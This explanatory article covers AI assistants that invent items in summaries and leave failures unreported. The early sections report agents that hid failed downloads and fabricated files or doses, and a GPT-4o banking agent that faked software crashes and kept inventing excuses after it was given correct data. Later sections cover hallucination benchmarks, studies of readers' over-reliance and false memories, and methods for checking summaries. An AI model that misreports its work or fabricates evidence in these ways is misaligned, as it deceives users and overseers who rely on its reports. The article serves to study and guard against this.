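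The download tasks also asked the agent to use the file afterwards. Without this second step, the three models reported the download problem more often, by 2.5 to 20 percentage points. But they did not fabricate fewer files, and two of them fabricated slightly more. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference.

Finally, the researchers told the agents not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly. Unreported failures fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi-K2 and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues call these reductions limited, which is harsh for drops of 33 to 48 percentage points. Still, a user who directly tells an agent to report problems would not expect it to ignore the instruction a quarter to half of the time.

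The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested left much less fabrication. Perhaps it worked better because it specified exactly what the model should write after a failure, whereas a ban on guessing doesn't specify an alternative. This is only a guess, since the studies differed in so many other ways.

### Is "deception" the right word?

Guo and colleagues' definition does not require an intention to mislead. They think the behavior can arise without one because training favors answers that look helpful and complete and because error messages have little effect on what the agent does next.

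In one task, an agent was looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto. Its log contained the line "Dose found: None", but it reported a specific dose to the user with a plausible explanation. The agent's context window showed that the search had failed, so a lack of information about the failure can't explain the answer. Agents that fabricated a file also created false evidence for their reports.

But deceiving people usually means trying to make them believe something false, and a report can contradict the record for other reasons. Just as Claude 3.5 Haiku finished its sentence about bomb ingredients before refusing, an agent that must return a number may go on to produce one after its search fails. The definition also covers an agent that was itself misled, because the software returned an empty result with a success status and the agent took it at face value.

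The word "dishonest" raises similar difficulties in Sethi and colleagues' work. A model that gives "[REDACTED]" as an account balance has made an error but hidden very little.

A log can show whether the model received notice of a failure, but not why the final report left it out. "Unreported failure" is a better name for what both experiments measured because it doesn't imply a motive. The reason for the omission may matter to developers, since clearer error messages would help a model that overlooks failures but might do little for one that conceals them.

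### Correct data that arrives too late

A small study suggests that when a file fails to upload and the model has started inventing things, sending the file again in the same conversation may not always fix the problem.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, began with an incident involving a banking agent that used GPT-4o. During a test, a user threatened that the agent's connection would "die" unless it provided some information. The agent replied three times with a fake software crash, including invented technical details. No crash had occurred, and the agent carried on normally when the user offered a security code instead.

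The researchers then gave GPT-4o agents conflicting instructions. In one version, the agent had to help a customer with a bill but could not open the billing records. Over successive stages, they also removed honest ways out, such as stepping out of the assigned role. The agents invented no obstacles in the 360 turns where these options were open. With fewer options, one agent blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module that did not appear in its instructions.

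The researchers supplied the correct balance and payment date partway through the conversation. In a trial where the agent had not yet invented anything, it used this information. After one invented explanation, it acknowledged the information but still claimed there was a system problem. In trials with three and six earlier inventions, it ignored the information and kept making up excuses.

In two more trials, the agent ignored the correct data, but its stricter instructions forbade it to take back earlier claims, so it could not have corrected itself without breaking a rule. The other four trials are more informative, though each was a single run with an old model in a setting designed to block honest answers.

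A shop manager's assistant is unlikely to have such instructions. But if it has already invented 20 complaints, they stay in its context window when the manager provides the real file, and some could carry over into the next list. Starting a new conversation removes the old list and takes little effort.

### Unreported obstacles in newer models

Recent system cards suggest that models have improved, but not steadily. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests for "input hallucinations" and separates missing context, such as a document the user mentions but does not provide, from missing capability, such as a tool the model does not have. The user can fix the first problem by attaching the document, but may not be able to fix the second.

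For its GPT-6 Astra system card (2026), OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol left it out 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, though this ratio doesn't show how often either model did so. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behavior, so the rates in those products may be lower.

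According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's safety standards. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, although some of the problem remained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the system card's finding that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. They performed about as well as that model on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that omissions of obstacles, such as a missing file, increased in two tests. It also reports that added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially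 reduce these omissions.

An agent can fail to report an obstacle without inventing anything. If the manager's complaints were in five files and the agent could open only four, it could summarize those four accurately and never mention the fifth. Every line in the summary would match a real complaint, but the manager couldn't tell from the summary that a file was missing.

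## How often do summaries contain invented items?

Researchers created most of those missing files and broken tools on purpose. Assistants often do have the text they are summarizing, and even then published error rates range from about 1% to more than 70%. The studies tested different models, but they also counted different things, so a rate of 1.5% in one study can describe much the same performance as 14% in another.

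One of the highest figures comes from the oldest study, Maynez et al. (2020), whose annotators found unsupported words in more than 70% of the systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) cites the same study for a figure of "over 30%", which is technically true but much too low. But the test was hard to pass. Annotators found unsupported words about as often in the journalists' own summaries, which were the articles' opening sentences and often contained details that the rest of the text did not repeat.

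### Two leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI systems, publishes a ranking of models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Each model summarizes the same articles and is told to use only the information in them and not to infer anything. HHEM, a checker that the company also sells, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A hallucinated summary counts once, however many errors it contains.

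By late 2025 the leading models' scores were close together, so Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are simple texts, such as a first-person article about panic attacks. The others are harder, such as a page from an electronic device's manual.

The lowest rate at the relaunch was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. It is not clear why these models did worse than a small one, but they may draw more inferences, which the instructions forbid and the checker may penalize even when they are reasonable. Longer and harder articles generally produced higher rates.

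Models can also refuse to summarize an article, and refusals don't count toward the rate. A model could therefore rank higher by refusing the difficult articles. To guard against this, Vectara reports how often each model answers and limits its top 25 list to models that answered at least 95% of the time.

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, covers question answering and rewriting as well as summarization. Each example combines a document, a request about it and an instruction to answer only from the document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept these tasks but replaced the three older checking models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A response fails if any claim that needs support from the document lacks it.

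The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, and GPT-5.1 50.0%, almost 20 points below its predecessor, GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that models had to answer from memory, so knowing more evidently doesn't make a model better at sticking to a document.

A response can fail because it contains invented items or because it avoids the request, so the best model's score of 74.2% does not mean that it invents something in a quarter of its responses. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". It invents nothing, but it fails because it is too vague to be useful.

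The checkers also fail more responses than people do. On a test set of 320 responses, human raters failed about 21%. Judging by the accuracy figures that Cheng and colleagues published for their checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 23% of the same responses and GPT-5 about 36%. Changing the checker can therefore move a model's score by more than 10 points, so it is risky to compare the 74.2% with the top score of 83.6% in December 2024, when the older checkers were used.

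Both sets of results date from late 2025 and cover none of the models released in 2026.

### Answers about the news

On both leaderboards, the model starts with the right document. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, tested assistants that had to find their own sources. Working in 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. Journalists then judged more than 3,000 responses on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context.

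Forty-five percent of the responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% figure is a poor measure of fabrication, because an answer with no attribution may be entirely true. It is a fair measure of whether a news organization would be happy with the answers. Even the 20% figure mixes invented details with other mistakes. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, which was out of date but not made up. Some of the errors may also have come from the search for sources rather than the summarizing.

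A smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, came closer to counting fabricated items. It found that 13% of the quotations the same four assistants attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article. A quotation should match its source word for word, so it is easier to check than a line in a list of complaints, which is usually a paraphrase.

### Medical notes and clinical trials

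One of the lowest rates comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to compare AI-written consultation notes with the transcripts. Their main result, as cited by Williams (2026) in *Faithful by Design*, was that 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained a hallucination. Of those hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or care.

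Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately. The notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of transcript sentences, and about 17% of these omissions were major. The hallucination rate, by contrast, is a share of the sentences in the notes. Because transcripts are much longer than notes, the clinicians found several times as many omissions as hallucinations.

The results of the study by Williams look much worse for AI. The study used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to summarize the records of 200 clinical trials. Each model summarized each record once for healthcare providers, once for patients and once for the organizations that pay for treatment, for a total of 1,800 summaries. The models were instructed to add nothing that was not in the record and to acknowledge missing data.

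One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55, followed by the accuracy of numerical results, at 2.29.

Williams doesn't convert these averages into rates, but arithmetic gives a range. An average of 1.55 across 51 outputs means a total of 79 points. If no output scored 3, then 28 scored 2 and 23 scored 1. If no output scored 2, then 14 scored 3 and 37 scored 1. So between 45% and 73% of the outputs scored 1, meaning they had a clear violation.

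That range is surprising for models explicitly told not to add anything, but it depends on one person's judgment of 51 outputs. An automatic checker scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims, so the other summaries add little evidence.

The definition of an unsupported claim is also broad. It includes a sentence explaining how a drug works if the trial record doesn't contain that explanation, even if the sentence is correct and helps a patient understand the result. It also includes an invented side effect, which is far more dangerous.

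### How small rates add up

A rate of 1.47% per sentence may be close to a rate of 13.6% per summary, even though it looks much lower. A summary contains many sentences, and any of them can contain a mistake.

Suppose each item in a summary has a probability p of being invented, and an error in one item doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n items are real is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

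chance of at least one invented item = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 50-item summary with a 1% error rate, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

| Chance that each item is invented | 10 items | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

The same formula works in reverse. If each summary on Vectara's leaderboard made 10 separate claims, a rate of 13.6% per summary would correspond to about 1.5% per claim, almost the same as the rate per sentence in the consultation notes. A ninefold difference between two published rates can therefore come entirely from measuring per summary rather than per sentence. The match doesn't show that the models were equally faithful, because the number of claims is an assumption and the texts and definitions differ.

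The difference in units doesn't fully explain the gap between these rates. At 1.47% per sentence, a 10-sentence summary would have about a 14% chance of containing a hallucination. The clinical-trial summaries were only 150 to 200 words long, yet at least 45% of the scored outputs had a clear violation. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to a broader definition, a different task, and the judgment of a single annotator.

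The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. The three invented complaints in the shop manager's list could all come from the need to reach 20 lines, and if a file never arrives, the whole list may be invented.

When errors come in groups, fewer summaries contain any, but the affected ones contain more. With an average error rate of 1% and 50 items per summary, one summary in 100 would be affected if every error fell in an entirely invented summary, and half would be if no summary had more than one error. The 39.5% expected from independent errors lies between these extremes, and none of these studies has the data to show where a real assistant would fall.

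A manager who receives 20 lines every week reads 1,040 lines in a year. If 1% of lines are invented, about 10 of them will describe complaints that nobody made, whether they are spread across 10 lists or all in one.

### Which rates count invented items

None of the main figures counts only wholly fabricated items.

| Study | Who judged | Unit | Main result | What counts besides invented content |
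|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | People | One-sentence summary | Over 70% had unsupported words | Distorted details |
| Vectara | One checker | Summary | 3.3% failed for the best model | Distorted details and perhaps inferences |
| Cheng and colleagues | Two checkers | Response | 25.8% failed for the best model | Distorted details and responses that avoid the request |
| EBU and BBC | Journalists | Response | 45% had a significant problem | Poor sourcing, missing context and outdated facts |
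| Asgari and colleagues | Clinicians | Sentence | 1.47% had a hallucination | Distorted details, such as a symptom the patient denied |
| Williams | One annotator | Summary | 45% to 73% had a clear violation (calculated from the average) | True background information |

The rate of wholly fabricated items should be lower than most of these figures, perhaps much lower. Belem and colleagues found that only a small share of errors were outright inventions, although they tested older models and did not specify the number of bullets.

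The manager asked for exactly 20 lines, but none of the studies in the table required a fixed number of items. Vectara's instructions gave models a set sentence to use if they could not summarize an article, and the clinical-trial prompts told them to acknowledge missing data. Both instructions make it easier for a model to leave a gap. *Padding to k* showed that requiring a set number of entries makes this harder, so a low rate of invented items on a leaderboard may not carry over to such requests.

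Customer complaints could also be easier to summarize than the leaderboard texts, since twenty short messages contain far less text than a 32,000-token document and are far simpler than a technical manual. There is no good way to combine these differences into one estimate for the manager's list.

### No public rate for inboxes and calendars

The largest gap in this evidence is on summaries of personal data. The studies used news articles, trial records, web documents and medical transcripts, which the judges could read. An outside researcher can't read a stranger's inbox, and so can't tell whether a summary of its emails is accurate. In Chad Olson's case, Google did the checking.

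Companies that run both the assistant and the mailbox are better placed to measure this, although they would need permission to examine private messages. Outsiders could build artificial mailboxes, much as Sethi and colleagues built fictional company systems. Because they would know every message in advance, they could count both inventions and omissions. But a test mailbox is likely to be tidier than a real one, with fewer long threads, duplicate notices and half-finished conversations.

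Leaderboard rates are also incomplete for users because they only cover cases where the assistant already has the right text. They leave out errors that begin with a failed or incomplete search of the inbox.

Users can count errors in their own summaries, but a small sample is a poor measure of a low error rate. Finding no inventions in 100 lines doesn't show that the assistant never makes anything up. If errors are independent, an assistant that invents 3% of its lines would still produce 100 clean lines about one time in 20.

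## Do readers notice invented items?

Users can count only the errors they notice, and some are much easier to notice than others. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* describes an AI-drafted police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog* in the background. Anyone can tell that this is wrong without hearing the recording. The invented complaint about a torn coat lining is plausible, so the manager can't tell from the summary alone that it is false.

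### Why an invented complaint looks ordinary

A model writes invented and real lines in the same way, so the invented line about the coat is on topic and similar in length and tone to the lines around it. The three missing complaints are even harder to notice because they leave no gap in the numbering.

A manager who had read all 20 complaints might notice that none mentioned a coat, but people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the source. Relying on summaries may also leave them knowing less. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from a chatbot or a web search. The chatbot users gave fewer concrete facts afterwards.

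Checking can also use up the time that the tool saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out. Knowing about AI doesn't always help, either. In May 2026, The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, the AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had made up.

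### How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from handing over part of a task, such as using a calculator for a sum, while still thinking about the rest.

The two University of Pennsylvania researchers ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

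In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

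The second figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the assistant available, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The assistant's wrong answers reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but that average includes cases where participants didn't consult it. If the wrong answers affected only those who consulted the assistant, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

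Having the assistant raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The other two experiments tested whether circumstances change this behavior. One gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them immediately whether they were right.

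| Conditions | Wrong answers followed, when people consulted the assistant | Puzzles solved without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| No payment or feedback | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 57.7% | 64.2% |

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow a wrong answer. Payment and feedback made them more careful, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Even with both, participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

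If feedback was the important part, the manager is at a disadvantage because they get very little of it. Nothing happens when they read about the torn coat, and they may never learn that the complaint was invented. If each line independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a manager who checks all 20 lines every week will find nothing invented in about four weeks out of five, which gives them little reason to keep checking. Colleagues may not give them much reason either. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

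The percentages may not apply to summaries. Someone who doubts an answer to a puzzle can solve it using only what is on the screen, whereas the manager has to open the complaints file. But comparing a line of the summary with a complaint takes no clever reasoning, while the researchers chose their puzzles because people tend to get them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

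### When the reader has seen the original

Readers who already know the source, such as a manager who answered several of the complaints during the week, should be better able to catch an invented item. But a wrong summary may also change what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this with a video of a car accident.

Researchers first examined how well AI could summarize two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The clips were nearly identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized each clip five times, with instructions to stick to the facts and invent nothing.

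All 20 summaries of a clip contained errors, between seven and 21 each, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians. Omissions were a bigger problem, since the summaries left out about half of the central details on average, and 19 didn't mention that a car hit a pedestrian.

ChatGPT added invented material to seven of its 10 summaries and Gemini to five, going by the percentages in Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*. But all 10 of Gemini's summaries were wrong about something important, compared with three of ChatGPT's.

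These results are terrible, but they are weak evidence about summaries of text. The same Gemini model came first on Vectara's relaunched leaderboard of article summaries. Twenty summaries of two very similar clips are also too few to establish a general error rate for video.

In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips and returned one or two days later to read a 21-sentence ChatGPT summary, which the researchers had edited to include either the correct sign or the wrong one. Participants saw one sentence per page, which made skimming difficult, and then answered 12 two-choice questions from their memory of the video.

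Among those who read the accurate version, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading version, which is less than expected from guessing. When asked whether the scene took place by day or by night, 96.6% answered correctly, so inattention to the video doesn't explain the result.

Misleading information can distort people's memories of what they saw, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. It is much older than AI. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of an accident, then misled some of them about which of two road signs had appeared. Many of those people later misremembered the sign. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment which found that a chatbot could also create false memories by slipping small falsehoods into a conversation.

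The accurate summary probably reminded some participants of a sign they had forgotten, and the misleading one may have supplied an answer to people who had never noticed the sign, so the gap of 39 percentage points doesn't mean that 39% of people lost a correct memory. Still, a reader who checks a misleading summary against memory may find that the two agree.

Sim and colleagues also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the people told it was by an AI chose the correct sign, compared with 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber, and the difference was not significant. TecnoAndroid reports that trust in AI made no clear difference either. These results contrast with the puzzle experiments, perhaps because people have less control over what they remember than over whether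 they follow advice.

The experiment tested a distortion of a real detail, and the researchers chose the error themselves. An invented complaint might be easier to reject because the reader has no memory of anything like it. Participants also weren't told to look for mistakes, so someone actively checking might do better. But a manager who vaguely remembers a torn coat after reading the list shouldn't treat that memory as confirmation, and needs to find the complaint itself.

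### What review summaries change

A summary can also influence a decision without inventing anything. Researchers at the University of California San Diego gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product 52% of the time after reading an original and 84% of the time after reading a summary, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. In the article's example, a summary describes a headlamp as bright and versatile but leaves out the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and a fiddly charging port.

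Everything in that summary could be faithful to the review, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice an invented feature. It is good evidence that selection and emphasis affect what they decide. The headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* also includes an "alarming 60% hallucination rate", but that figure comes from a separate test in which models answered questions about the products, not from the summaries participants read.

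AI summaries don't always make a product sound better, either. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often four older models changed a text's overall tone when summarizing it. Most changed it in about 15% of cases, and one in 34.5%. With Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. The jump from 52% to 84% is therefore unlikely to apply to every review summary.

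Readers may not realize that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw both AI summaries and user reviews generally said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries influenced participants more than the reviews did about twice as often as participants ranked the summaries first, and even summaries they had marked as unhelpful often influenced them. A warning not to trust AI may therefore do little for readers who already believe they distrust it.

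### A football match that never took place

In a case from England, several people handled a document containing an invented item, but the truth about it took months to come out.

In October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police, which had recommended the ban, later gave the group a paper that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United. That match never took place, and the reference came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. A parliamentary inquiry, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), gives the sequence of events.

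| Date | Review or hearing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | The advisory group decides on the ban | The police paper is dated a week later |
| 21 October | A national football policing unit reviews the force's intelligence and decisions | The paper is dated two days later |
| 24 October | The advisory group meets again | It receives the paper, and the ban remains |
| 1 December | MPs ask the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match | He blames "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
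| 6 January 2026 | MPs question Guildford again | He says it came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to the committee | He confirms that it came from Copilot |

The invented match can't have caused the original decision, and the football policing unit had no chance to catch it. But the force missed it when preparing the paper, and the advisory group missed it at its second meeting. Other AI-generated errors may have mattered more. On 10 October, before the ban, the police sent the group a letter with questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of those claims came from an AI search.

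The Home Affairs Committee agreed with the chief inspector of constabulary that confirmation bias had affected the police assessment. The police already saw Maccabi fans as unusually dangerous, so another match involving them fitted the case the police were making. The committee also found that the advisory group had not challenged the police evidence enough, although it understood why the group would not want to second-guess a partner organization.

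Later readers also knew less about where the claim came from. The use of Copilot was unauthorized, and Guildford did not know about it at first. The match would have looked like ordinary police intelligence to anyone reading the paper.

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs, but it criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" for not looking into the matter after they first questioned him. Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the controversy over the ban forced him out of his job. Football results are public, so anyone who received the paper could have looked up the match, whereas checking a customer complaint requires access to private records.

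## How can a user check a summary against the records?

A user who can open the source records can find invented items that look ordinary in the summary. Greater Dandenong, a council in Melbourne, asked Copilot to draft a report on more than 50 pages of written feedback and social media comments. The draft looked impressive, with clear themes and strong supporting points. When the communications team looked more closely, they found that Copilot had made up some of the quotations and themes.

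Sam Illingworth (2026) describes in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* how Claude summarized a paper in April and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a study of poems that people wrote in workshops about environmental change. It didn't look at memory. Illingworth noticed the mistake only because the paper was familiar, but a reader who didn't know the paper could have searched a copy for "27%" and found nothing.

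The checks below start with the cheapest. They assume that the manager has the complaints file open beside the list.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm which records the assistant read | A missing file, or one that arrived incomplete | Anything that goes wrong after the records arrive |
| Ask for a record number and a short quotation for each line | Lines with no record, and records used twice | Wrong numbers and invented quotations |
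| Search the file for each quotation | Invented quotations | Real quotations that don't support the line, and omissions |
| Recompute counts and totals | Wrong figures | Substitutions, which leave the total unchanged |
| Compare every line with its record, and every record with the list | Inventions, distortions and omissions | Only what the person checking overlooks |

### Which records did the assistant read?

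In *Gemini fabricating information*, a thread on a forum for Mac users, one person describes asking Gemini for a report on a chain of 59 emails. Counting the emails showed that the first version covered only about 20 of them. The user then split the emails into three batches, and Gemini quickly produced a new report. It seemed impressive until the user compared it with the emails and found details that were not in them, which counting could not have revealed.

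Some assistants display their tool calls, so the manager can see which files the assistant opened and how many messages it retrieved. If the tool calls aren't displayed, the manager can ask for the sender and date of the first, middle and last complaints and compare the answers with the file. An assistant that never received the file would have to guess these details. This is a much better test than asking whether it read everything, because it could say yes without reading anything.

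A model can also have the whole file and use very little of it. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, asked Copilot to find the main themes in five sets of health research data, some of them more than 150 pages long. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages. Record numbers would reveal this problem even if the model correctly answered a question about the last complaint.

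### A number and a quotation for each line

The manager can number the complaints from 1 to 20 before giving the file to the AI. The manager can then ask that each line of the summary include the complaint's number and five to ten words copied exactly from it, or "no record found" if there is nothing to copy. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a similar method for research interviews. The model worked through one segment at a time and tied each label to a particular excerpt, so that the researchers could trace the label back to the interview.

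The numbers can help the manager find invented lines even before opening a complaint. Seventeen lines have a real complaint behind them, but the three invented lines have no complaint to take a number from. If an invented line has no number, a number above 20, or a number that another line already uses, the manager will see the problem after sorting the list.

But the line about the torn coat lining could also be numbered 11, the number of the complaint about the cracked kettle. If the other two invented lines take the numbers of the double charge and the missing refund, the column runs from 1 to 20 without a gap and looks correct. The manager has to read complaint 11 to discover that it is about a kettle, and that the summary invented one complaint and left out another.

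The manager can check this faster by searching for the quotation instead of reading the whole complaint. The quotation alone isn't evidence that the complaint is real, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a complaint.

### Searching for the quotations

A simple text search can expose fabricated items. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro had to find errors planted in academic papers. Given 48 papers in batches of eight, the model found only four of the 144 planted errors. It also reported errors that were not in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave each one a page number and supposed original text. Searching the papers for these phrases would take seconds and find none of them.

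Searching only for the full quotation is too strict, however. Jowsey and colleagues searched for each quotation as a whole, then for any three consecutive words, and then for key words. They called a quotation fabricated only if they found nothing similar. On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated by this definition, 36.0% were exact, and 6.5% had altered wording but the same message. The rates differed greatly between the five datasets, and the test dates from September 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how Copilot performs now.

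The shorter searches matter because models sometimes leave words out of quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reanalyzed one of the same datasets with GPT-4o and a more careful procedure, which produced 273 quotations. The researcher looked up 21 of them and found them all in the data, but the model had left words out of four. Someone who searched only for the complete text could have mistaken those four for fabrications.

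A failed search can also mean that the file is incomplete. Jowsey and colleagues ran the same searches on quotations that human researchers had published from the five datasets, and on average could not find 14.8% of them. One of the projects had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, so some of its missing quotations may have come from the other 39. Similarly, the manager's search won't find a complaint that arrived as a photograph.

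Finding a summary's words in the records doesn't prove that the summary describes them correctly. emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes* describes a Gmail summary that showed a flight leaving earlier than planned, with the supposed old times crossed out. The flight had not changed, and the crossed-out times, which were in the booking email, belonged to the return flight. A search would have found those times and appeared to confirm the change, so users should always read the text around a match.

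### Recomputing counts and totals

Suppose the summary also says that eight customers complained about delivery. Models can be bad at this kind of counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records through a short text and asked models to count them. When the models answered immediately, their median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20.

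Models did much better when they reasoned first, typically by going through the records one at a time. Averaged over all the tested counts and text lengths, accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These were open-weight models, many of them small, and leading assistants should do better. Still, the manager can easily ask for a list of the delivery complaints before asking how many there are, and then check the list.

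Even a model that lists the records can lose count, because it can miss one at any step. Counting is harder when the model must also decide what belongs in the count. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of task in *Oolong*. The task resembles finding trends in customer messages, and the leading models of the time struggled with it even on texts of moderate length.

Counting records with code or a spreadsheet avoids the errors a model can make when it counts by reading. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), a model that read activity logs directly got one type of counting question right every time when there were about 14 events to count, but only 80% of the time when there were about 53. On the study's full set of questions, a system that computed answers in code was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for another memory system. The other system's counter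 depended on certain keywords, and in one group of tasks it got every count right for questions worded "how many times" but fewer than half for questions worded "how often".

A spreadsheet counts labels and words, not meanings, so someone has to read each complaint and label it first.

### Checking in both directions

All of these checks except the count start from the summary. They can show that the torn coat is an invention, but they may never lead the manager to the cracked kettle, which the summary leaves out. To find omissions reliably, the manager has to go through the file and look for each complaint in the summary.

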